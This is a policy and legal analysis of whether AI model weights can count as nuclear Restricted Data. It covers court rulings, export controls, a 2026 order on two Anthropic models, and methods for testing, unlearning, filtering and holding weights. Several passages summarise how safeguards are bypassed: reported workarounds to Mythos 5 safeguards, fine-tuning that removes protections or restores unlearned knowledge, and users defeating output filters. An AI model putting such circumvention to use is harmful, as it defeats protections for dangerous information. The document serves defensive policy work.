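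The rulings conflict less than they seem to. In Munich, the models output recognisable lyrics, and the court inferred that the models contained them. In London, Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because of how Stability had made them, and did not claim that they stored its pictures. Neither ruling supports a general rule that weights contain all of their training data or none of it.

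The Munich reasoning would help the American government's case where a model has memorised text. If a court can find that a set of probabilities contains song lyrics, it could also find that one contains a paragraph of a weapons report. RD would be easier to find in one respect, because copyright protects a particular form of words, whereas secret information remains secret when paraphrased.

In another respect, it would be harder to show that fact A came from the training data. A long lyric in a model's output can prove that the model copied it, since no model would write it by chance, but fact A may be a single number that the model guessed or calculated. Copyright also depends on copying, so someone who independently writes the same poem infringes nothing. Information can be RD even if nobody copied it, so the copyright cases offer no guidance on a model that derives fact A itself.

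The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the European Union's privacy regulators, took a different approach in its Opinion 28/2024. It considered when a model trained on personal data is anonymous and therefore outside the EU's main privacy law. The Board said regulators should assess each model individually. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data from it directly, including by probabilistic methods, and that someone could obtain such data from its answers, intentionally or not. Regulators should take account of all the means that people are reasonably likely to use.

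This is probably the most useful of the European approaches for RD. It concerns information rather than wording, and it can handle a model that gives the right answer only some of the time. It also treats the setting as relevant, since more people can try more methods on a publicly available model than on one that only a few employees use. That gives some support to Zhang and Henderson's distinction between open and closed models.

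However, the Board was interpreting a law whose definition of personal data depends partly on likelihood. The American definition of classified matter has no such element, and a report still contains RD even if thieves are unlikely to reach it. The opinion also concerns people whose data went into the model, so it does not address secrets that the model infers. Like the two court rulings, it would not be binding in the United States. An American official could still borrow its method, particularly if the department wanted a test for what weights "reveal".

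### Constitutional limits on classifying weights

If the department ordered a company not to publish its weights, the company would probably invoke the First Amendment. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the amendment probably does not protect weights but does protect most AI research.

They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans are partly expressive and partly functional. Training algorithms are likely to count as speech because engineers write, read and discuss them, whereas nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. They see weights as instructions to a machine, similar to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people do not normally read.

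Mark and Scher argue that model weights are not speech, relying on Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State, a 1990s case about an academic who wanted to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court protected the program's source code, the human-readable version. Mark and Scher read the ruling as denying the same protection to object code, but the court expressly gave no opinion on object code because the case did not involve any. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein is therefore weak support for their claim, although the claim may still be right.

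#### The government's awkward position

The government has to show that weights contain or reveal information to treat them as RD, but it would also want to show that they are machine instructions that communicate nothing to people, so that the First Amendment doesn't apply. Both can be true, since a file can hold information without being anyone's speech. But the better the government proves that a model's weights amount to a readable account of weapon design, the more the weights look like a publication.

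Courts also consider the reason for a restriction, and they are more tolerant of rules that regulate what software does than of rules that target a topic. An order that bars publishing weights because they can explain weapon design targets a topic, so it would normally have to pass strict scrutiny. This demanding test requires the order to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

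Mark and Scher cite two precedents that favor the government. In United States v. Alavi, an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code was speech, but the trial court let the charge stand. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. A court that followed Holder's reasoning might not require evidence that someone had used a particular model to build a weapon.

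American courts have also protected the right to receive speech, sometimes even when the speaker has no rights of their own. Mark and Scher accept that this is perhaps the best argument for protecting a model's outputs. A company could try to extend it to open weights, because people cannot receive the outputs of a model they are not allowed to run. But the argument does not answer the harder question of whether a right to receive information covers RD.

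#### Classifying research

Mark and Scher also consider a law that would classify AI research itself, such as a paper describing a new training method. They think the First Amendment would apply strongly to such a law. Forbidding publication would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To justify one on national security grounds, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. This standard comes from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War.

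They contrast this with a licensing system that requires approval before a developer releases a model. Such a system can survive a legal challenge if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. The procedure for RD has only some of these features. The Director has published criteria and cannot classify information when significant doubt remains. But the standards that matter most in practice are in guides that an uncleared developer cannot read, and section 1045.90 sets no deadline for the Secretary.

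The nuclear case is easier for the government than the general AI case, because nobody doubts what nuclear weapons can do. The government would still have to connect that danger to a particular file. Anyone building a weapon also needs special nuclear material, which a model cannot supply, so a court could reasonably question whether the harm from publishing weights is immediate. Irreparable harm is easier to show, since nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

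#### Whether Congress has given enough authority

Mark and Scher conclude that agencies cannot restrict the release of models or classify AI research without new legislation. The Supreme Court now expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Since Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

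The conclusion is less certain for RD, because the Atomic Energy Act already covers "all data" on weapon design. An order about one model that recites weapon designs would rest on that language. A rule that treated every sufficiently capable model as potential RD would reach much of the AI industry, and a court might well require express authorization from Congress. In either case, judges would decide for themselves whether the department was right to say that weights "contain" RD. They would consider how thorough, well reasoned and consistent its view was, but the department currently has no published view.

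A court may not rule soon on whether model weights can be RD, because prosecutions involving RD are rare, partly because a trial can expose more secrets. According to Mark and Scher, prosecutors often use the Espionage Act even when RD is involved. They did so after the 2008 arrest of Ben-Ami Kadish, an American who had passed roughly 150 documents to Israel, including RD on nuclear weapons.

### What the weapons laboratories do with weights

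The three national security laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have built a prototype of a shared language model by exchanging weights instead of data. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, a reprint of a Sandia article, describes the prototype. NNSA's advanced computing program paid for the work.

In this method, called federated learning, each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data, which stays at the laboratory. Software then collects the three sets of weights and averages them into a single model. If a weight is 0.2 at the first laboratory, 0.5 at the second and 0.8 at the third, the combined model uses 0.5. Each laboratory receives the averaged weights and starts the next round of training from them.

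A memorandum of understanding between the laboratories' computing executives permits the exchange of weights and covers how they manage the data. The memorandum is not evidence that officials regard weights trained on classified data as unclassified, because the Sandia account does not state that the pilot used classified data. It describes the datasets as unique and "not easily shareable", which could also apply to unclassified data with commercial or other restrictions. An NNSA official said that the agency will need to train models on classified datasets, but this describes a future need rather than the pilot.

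Even if the data had been classified, the exchange would not have shown that the weights were unclassified. All three laboratories handle RD and could send it to one another on suitable systems if the recipients had the right clearances and a need to know. An agreement to exchange weights might therefore be an arrangement for exchanging classified matter.

The laboratories in the project plan more research to ensure that the model does not memorise or replicate the shared data. They would not need this research if averaging the weights had solved the problem, so a developer should not argue that its weights are safe because it combined them from several sources.

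The Department of Energy may already have decided how its laboratories should treat weights trained on RD, but that decision could be in a classification guide, which outsiders cannot consult. Part 1045 would support treating those weights as classified at the level of the training data until someone reviews them, though it provides no method for the review. A private developer could include the question in its letter to the Director of Classification without naming a particular model.

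### What export controls reach

Export controls can restrict a model without anyone deciding whether its weights are RD. Two sets of rules matter most. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover technical data about defense articles. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department administers, cover technology with both civilian and military uses. (The Department of Energy has separate export rules for unclassified nuclear technology, in part 810 of title 10.)

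Both ITAR and EAR can apply to what a model writes. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the definitions depend on what technical information is for, not on whether a person or a machine produced it. The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the article, tested public models from four American developers with the help of an ITAR specialist. Every model produced information likely to be controlled in at least one category. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. It also has not published the categories, so its results do not show whether any were nuclear.

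Export controls, unlike the rules for RD, usually exclude information that is already public. But a model's answer does not count as public merely because anyone can use the model. Each answer goes to one user, and the model may have combined public facts into something nobody has published. This argument resembles classification by association but has a different legal basis.

An article in Just Security treats the company that runs a closed model as the likely exporter, because that company controls who has access. Civil liability for an unauthorized export does not depend on intent, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model. A company may also make a "deemed export" by releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which makes internal testing risky when foreign employees can use a version without safeguards. According to the article,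 neither department has issued authoritative guidance on model outputs.

Controls on weights themselves are less developed. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added model weights to the EAR's list of controlled items, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

| | Restricted Data | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
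| What brings an item under the rules | The subject of the information | An entry on a control list, or a letter naming the item or recipient |
| Who cannot have it | Anyone without authorization, including Americans | Foreign recipients, where the rules require a license |
| Effect of publication | Does not declassify the information | Published information is generally outside the rules |
| How control ends | A decision to declassify the information | A license, a rule change or a new letter |

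### The 2026 order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had withheld an earlier version from the public because it was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. On 9 June, Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available with added safeguards and gave selected organizations access to Mythos 5. News reports then suggested that the government and a company using the models had found a way around some of the safeguards.

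Three days after the release, Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a named company or item without a general rule. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter required Anthropic to get a license before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere. The letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a section of the EAR about foreign military intelligence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government did not publish the letter at the time.

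The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for every customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

Commerce then relaxed the order in stages, and the whole episode lasted 18 days. A letter of 26 June removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter also covered their foreign employees, as Tech Policy Press noted. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable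 5 after the government had spent two weeks working with the company.

None of these accounts describes the government as treating the weights as RD, and its actions would make little sense if it had. Under the order, Americans without clearances could lawfully use both models. If the weights had been RD, neither those people nor most of Anthropic's engineers could lawfully have had them, and a letter from the Commerce Secretary could not have ended the restriction.

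The order's legality was also disputed. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis. But the section that Commerce relied on is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, and Mayer Brown called a license requirement for every foreign person "without precedent". A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. Because Commerce withdrew the requirement so soon, the case may never produce a ruling on that point.

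An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objected that the letter targeted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled output. This objection closely resembles the argument about capacity and records. Commerce may have been concerned about outputs that users could obtain later, but those did not yet exist, and the department had previously said that potential access to technology is not a release of it. The essay also doubted that Commerce had relied on a list entry for weights. Export lawyers and classification officials therefore face much the same question of whether the government can control a model because of what it might write.

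Commerce might send a similar letter about a model that could help with nuclear weapons, without settling whether the weights were RD. That would be much quicker than a determination by the Energy Secretary and would not require a public notice hinting at what information the model contains. But Americans without clearances could still hold and run the weights. The letter would also do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Forrest warns that action after release may not succeed against open models.

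## Testing and controlling weights that may reproduce Restricted Data

Anyone deciding how to guard a model needs to know what it can reproduce, whether or not its weights can legally be RD. Whether a model can reproduce a particular fact depends on how many times the testers ask, how much help they give, which tools the model has and whether anyone has trained it further. The testers need the correct answer to score the results, so a test for real RD has to run on a classified system.

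### What "able to reproduce" could mean

Suppose a model gives fact A in one out of 1,000 answers to a plain question, on average. The chance that 1,000 independent answers all omit fact A is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one includes it is about 63%.

| Number of answers | Chance that at least one is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
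| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% |

These figures matter to someone who holds the answer key. A user without the key who has 1,000 answers cannot tell which one is right. If she picks one at random, her chance of being correct is still one in 1,000, the same as if she had asked once. More answers help her only if she can check them, as a thief can check possible passwords by typing them in. A state with its own weapons scientists could check answers that an amateur could not.

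More answers also help if the model gives the right one more often than any wrong one. Suppose it gives the right value 30% of the time and no single wrong value more than 10% of the time. After 100 answers, the right value will almost certainly be the most common. But if the model gives one wrong value 60% of the time, the same user would confidently choose that value. A laboratory should therefore record how often the model gives the right answer and how often it gives each of its most common wrong answers.

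Testers should also compare the model's rate of correct answers with the rate expected from guessing. If an informed outsider would choose among 20 plausible values, he would be right one time in 20, so a model that is right one time in 1,000 does much worse than his guesses.

A test that finds no Restricted Data doesn't prove that the weights can't reproduce it. If none of 1,000 answers is correct, the true rate of correct answers could still be as high as about three in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a public service that received a million such questions would give the correct answer about 3,000 times.

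### Help, tools and further training

Suppose a laboratory tests a new model under four conditions. It runs the same tests on an older model, which it has good reason to think lacks fact A. The figures are invented.

| Condition | New model correct | Older model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Related public paper in the prompt | 1 in 20 | 1 in 25 |
| Web search | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
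| Further training on related text | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

With web search, both models got fact A right half the time, so the search engine probably supplied the answer. Without the second column, the laboratory might conclude that the new model's weights hold fact A. Only the last row suggests a difference between the two sets of weights.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found a similar effect with real models. They removed text about dual-use biology from the training data, and the resulting models knew little about the subject from memory but did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. *Deep Ignorance* also points out that a model with a search tool may offer little help beyond the search tool itself, which a person could use directly. A finding made with web search therefore describes the whole system and is weak evidence about whether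 the weights need protection.

Questions alone can miss knowledge that the weights still hold. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) explains that the worst behaviour testers find by varying prompts is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Changing the model itself, for example by training it a little more, often brings out knowledge that prompting missed. Anyone can make such changes to a model whose weights are public, so tests of that model should include them.

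But further training can also teach a model the knowledge that it seems to reveal. To control for this, Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without letting them learn from moves made when the king is in check, and later restored that part of the training. They also taught the same models a false rule of equal difficulty by consistently swapping which moves counted as correct. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much training data to learn the false rule as the true one, so they had evidently learned something relevant to the true rule from the rest of the game.

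A weapons laboratory could compare how quickly a model learns fact A with how quickly it learns a false statement of the same form. Because fact A may be a single number, the result would be less certain than in chess, where the researchers had thousands of positions to test.

A useful report that a model can reproduce a particular fact would also give the rate of correct answers, the number of answers, the help and tools provided, the amount of further training, and the result for a comparison model. An official would need these details to choose a level of protection.

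### What extraction studies have found

The most precise published measurements concern exact text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. They divided each book into overlapping 100-token passages, starting about every ten characters. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

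They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This is a demanding standard for 50 tokens in a row, because a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would complete the passage only about 0.5% of the time.

Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few books almost entirely. The table shows how much of two novels the researchers could extract at different minimum probabilities.

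| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B, the same book | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

In the top row, the same model has memorized 43% or 91% of the same book, depending on which probability threshold counts as memorization. An official asking whether weights "contain" a report would also have to choose a threshold.

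A low average rate of memorization can also hide individual documents that a model has memorized. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of passages in a random sample from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. A laboratory that tested a random sample of nuclear text could likewise miss the one document that the model has memorized. To avoid this, it would have to test documents and facts individually, and the list of what it tested would also need protection.

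Cooper and colleagues also checked whether the high probabilities reflected memorization or chance by testing a novel published after the Llama models' training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage in it had a probability of even one in a quadrillion, which is strong evidence that the high probabilities for other books came from training. Longer opening passages in the prompt brought out more memorized text, but some parts of the books could not be extracted however much of the text the prompt supplied.

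One advantage of their method for a classified test is that it creates no new transcripts. The software calculates the probability directly from the weights, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The laboratory still has to supply the secret text, and the result can reveal something about it.

#### Why a derived fact is harder to measure

The method works because a long passage has only one exact wording, but a fact can be worded in many ways. Suppose that a model always answers correctly but chooses among 2,000 equally likely wordings. Each wording would have a probability of 0.05%, which is below the 0.1% threshold. A test for exact text would detect no memorization, even though every answer was correct. Testers therefore have to judge the meaning of each answer, which requires someone who knows the fact.

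The control on unseen text also loses its force, because a model can calculate or guess a correct number that it has never seen.

Marosi and Antal's chess models show how much a model can learn about something absent from its training. The researchers trained one group of models only on games in which nobody gave check, then had them rank the legal replies in positions with a check. These models ranked the player's actual move first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models with full training.

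Such knowledge may not show up in ordinary answers. Another chess model, which had seen replies to check but had not been trained to predict them, gave nearly half its probability to moves that were illegal only because the king was in check. A tester reading its answers would probably conclude that it did not know the rule. In a separate experiment on written descriptions of molecules, a model gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.04% where the researchers had withheld training. Two small updates with the missing data raised the probability to 36%.

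Chess has rules that connect one position to another, so these results may not carry over to an arbitrary fact. But they show that a developer cannot prove a model is unable to produce a fact merely by showing that the fact was never in the training data.

### Removing or containing the knowledge

A developer can keep information out of the training data, train the model to lose it afterwards, block answers that contain it, or limit who can use the model. The public evidence on these methods comes from tests that use harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, mostly in biology and medicine. Most of it concerns models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which are much smaller than the most capable commercial models.

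#### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about dual-use biology. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder of two tests, which showed the possible answers separately. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

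The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best post-training methods could resist. Further training on ordinary text did not restore the knowledge either. The researchers accept that 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount", but they think good data may be hard to obtain. The biology dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

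Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical content out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. After removing only words and phrases, their largest model handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power, compared with about 30 times less after removing whole documents. Removing only words and phrases also slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the neighbouring subject.

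They also measured how much further training it took to restore the medical knowledge. Restoring it took 13 times as much data after the precise filter as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much after the whole-document filter. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering. The difference in subject matter may explain part of this gap, since medical facts appear in many documents about other things.

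Filtering is more of a delay than a permanent barrier. In Marosi and Antal's most advanced chess models, restoring the missing skill took less than 1% of the data that a new model would need, or 3.1–7.5% including preparatory training steps. As models improve, filtering leaves a larger gap, but closing it takes less data.

A filter for RD has to be broad. If a cleared expert removed only the public pages that contain secrets, anyone could find those pages by comparing the filtered dataset with the original. A filter that removes everything on weapon design reveals much less, though the model will also lose some knowledge of history and policy. The developer should not publish the removed documents as a collection. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed as a precaution, even though they worked with harmless substitutes.

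#### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose specific knowledge. Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology, where guessing scores about 25%. They then modified each model in several ways and recorded the highest score.

| Method | After unlearning | After the most effective modification |
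|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 36% |

Every method looked successful at first, but seven of the eight models then recovered to between 57% and 71%. The researchers found that 16 steps of further training could easily undo the best methods. The eighth model, in the last row, recovered much less, but it had lost most of its ability to hold an ordinary conversation.

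Later work suggests that the knowledge comes back because unlearning mainly alters how the model turns its knowledge into an answer. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares models layer by layer before and after unlearning, and finds that the first two-thirds of the layers barely changed in most of the languages tested. Recovery is not always complete. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), retrained models did much better than unlearned ones but did not return to the original level, especially after losing 30–50% of the material.

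A low test score also does not show what else unlearning changed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) examined 12 unlearning methods by measuring how strongly a model's predictions on a subject depend on each weight. On one Llama model, three methods changed this measure by less than 1.5% on every subject. Another, random misdirection, changed it by about 7% on the target subject and 6% on related material the model was supposed to keep. Using such a method to remove knowledge of weapon design might damage knowledge of reactor physics almost as much.

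Unlearning also has a problem specific to RD. Developers usually need examples of what the model should lose, and Che and colleagues used 1,600 for each method. Examples of fact A would be RD, so a company without clearances could not hold them. It could try to remove a broad subject using public text, but it could not tell whether the model had also lost fact A.

#### Output filters and restricted access

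An output filter checks answers before users see them. Suppose a model gives fact A once in 1,000 answers and a filter stops 95% of those. A million questions would produce about 1,000 answers containing fact A, and about 50 would reach users. A determined user can keep asking, so the company has to notice repeated attempts and close the accounts making them.

Users look for ways round filters as well. Rathi and Radford write that methods that take few resources to find defeat even these defences, while O'Brien and colleagues say that input filters can significantly reduce the number of successful attempts but are unlikely to stop them all. Filters also provide no protection once weights are stolen.

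Restricted access means serving the model only to approved people, or keeping the weights private and monitoring how customers use the model. Researchers cannot test restricted access in the same way, because how well it works depends on the company's security and on whom the company approves.

Retrieval combines well with filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without certain knowledge and give trusted users a separate database that the model can search. A weapons laboratory could do the same on a classified system. The RD would stay in documents, which existing rules already cover, and each user could search only the documents for which they have a need to know. If a model were trained on those documents, it would be much harder to limit what each user could see, because anyone who can question the model may be able to obtain anything in it.

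| Remedy | Result under later training or pressure | Protects stolen or published weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Held for up to 10,000 steps in one study, but not when the prompt supplied the information | Partly |
| Unlearning | Most methods failed within 16 steps | Very little |
| Output filters | Stop many attempts, but not all | No |
| Restricted access | Depends on the company's security and choice of users | No |

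Filtering the training data is the method best supported by evidence, but a developer has to do it before training. For an existing model, the realistic choice is restricted access with an output filter, and unlearning can add a little protection.

### Four levels of custody

The Department of Energy has published no custody rules for model weights. The levels below are one way to apply the general rules on Restricted Data, and a company would have to agree on the details with the department.

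| Level | Who can open the weights | Where the model runs | Public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial security | Staff who need them for work | Company or commercial cloud servers | Yes |
| Limited access | A short list of named people, after a check on nationality | A few servers with separate encryption keys and complete access logs | Yes, through filters |
| Hold | Two or three custodians | Nowhere, except for an official test | No |
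| Full RD handling | People with the right clearance and a need to know | A system authorized for RD at the right level | No |

**Ordinary commercial security** suits a model that does no better on the test than a comparison model or an informed guesser. It adds no cost, and the company can keep improving the model and let outside researchers examine it. The case for it is strongest when the model has only learned physics, because stricter rules would then deprive many people of a useful tool while protecting little information that isn't available elsewhere. The risk is that the test missed something and the weights may already be on thousands of servers when it is discovered.

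**Limited access** is a reasonable default for a capable model that nobody has yet tested on a classified system. It prevents casual copying, and because the company knows where every copy is, it can later move the model to a stricter level. However, engineers lose some convenience, foreign staff may have to work on other projects, and customers cannot run the model on their own machines.

**A hold** makes sense when a test has found that the model gives fact A often enough for a user to recognize it, but no official has decided what to do. The company stops the service and locks the weights to limit exposure until someone decides. It loses the model's revenue, and the wait could be long because the Secretary of Energy has no deadline for a decision about private information. A hold does not make it lawful to keep RD on commercial servers.

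**Full RD handling** would apply if the department decided the weights were RD, or if a laboratory had trained them on RD. The rules on clearances and foreign access would then cover everyone who could open the weights or query the model freely.

Offering the model to the public would be practically impossible, because human classifiers could not review millions of conversations. The government could still use the model, perhaps in NNSA's Secret/Restricted Data cloud, unless the model could reproduce Top Secret RD. Testing whether it reproduces one fact cannot rule that out, because the result does not show whether it can reproduce another.

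The case for full handling is that a single theft could expose everything the model can reproduce, since the thief could question it for as long as he liked. The case against it is that it protects less than its cost suggests if other models can reproduce the same information. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. If so, securing one company's model may delay access to fact A by about a year. This argument does not apply to a model trained on classified reports, since other developers don't have those reports.

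A request to put one model on hold can reveal a test result, just as a request to delete one transcript can. The two sides could agree to put every new model on hold for a fixed period while the government tests it, regardless of what the testers find. This would hide a worrying result until the period ended, but if the model never returned to service, its absence would then suggest the result.

#### Copies, fine-tuned versions and distilled models

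A custody decision has to cover more than one file. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the Commerce Department's NTIA, counts the original weights, checkpoints saved during training and fine-tuned versions as different types of weights. An exact copy should get the same protection as the original, and the company has to sanitize any copy it cannot move.

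Compressed versions of a model need their own test. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with less numerical precision, which makes it cheaper to run. Ataee and Triantafillou cite research in which this compression restored knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed, so the compressed version may be able to reproduce more than the version that passed the test.

Fine-tuned versions can also be more or less likely than their parent to reproduce Restricted Data. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that developers apply after training to disrupt how the model processes certain material. Models whose training data had been filtered did not change. A customer who fine-tunes an unlearned model on company manuals might therefore unintentionally restore some of the lost knowledge. It is safer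 to keep each fine-tuned version at the parent's level until someone has tested it.

Fine-tuning often produces a small separate file, called an adapter, that changes how the main model behaves. A laboratory could train an adapter on RD inside a classified system and keep the main model outside that system unclassified. The laboratory would have to protect the adapter and any copy of the model combined with it.

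A distilled model is a new, usually smaller model trained on another model's answers. It does not copy the original weights, so it may lack some of the information in the original. If the answers were all about cooking, there is little reason to classify the new model. If some of them contained fact A, those answers are potentially classified matter, and the new model may reproduce them.

Distillation can help remove knowledge. Rathi and Radford describe earlier work in which a new model learned from one that had undergone unlearning, and matched a model trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the models in that work had at most 500 million weights, so the method may not work on large ones. A company that wants to use a distilled model more freely should get it tested before anyone classifies it, because afterwards only an authorized official could lower its classification.

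### Why released weights cannot be recalled

All of these levels depend on the company knowing who has the weights. NTIA explains that developers who publish weights give up control over how people use them and cannot withdraw access. A website can remove the file, but people who have downloaded it can still share it. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single website could take it down.

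Users can also run the model on their own computers, where the developer doesn't see the questions or answers. They can remove its safeguards through fine-tuning, which takes far less money and skill than training a new model, and distribute the modified model. Very large models are slightly easier to control, because people are more likely to run them in commercial data centers, whose operators can respond to a legal request.

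A request to remove one model because of nuclear information would draw attention to it, just as a public notice would. If the developer published a safer replacement, the old version would still work.

The same qualities make open weights useful. NTIA lists benefits for research, competition and privacy. A hospital, for example, can run a model without sending patient data to anyone. In 2024 the agency found too little evidence to restrict open weights or to rule out future restrictions, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks. It acknowledged that evidence of a risk might appear only after someone had released a model that posed it.

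For nuclear information, the practical response is to test the model before releasing its weights and to leave a margin for later improvements in what users can get from it. A model that gives fact A once in 1,000 answers today may give it more often in two years, when users have better tools and more data for further training, and the developer will not be able to change the copies they hold. The developer can first serve the model through its own systems, then give the weights to approved researchers, and publish them only if neither stage reveals a problem. Each stage may take months, and competitors may release their own models in the meantime, but the developer can still decide not to publish the weights at any point before the last stage.
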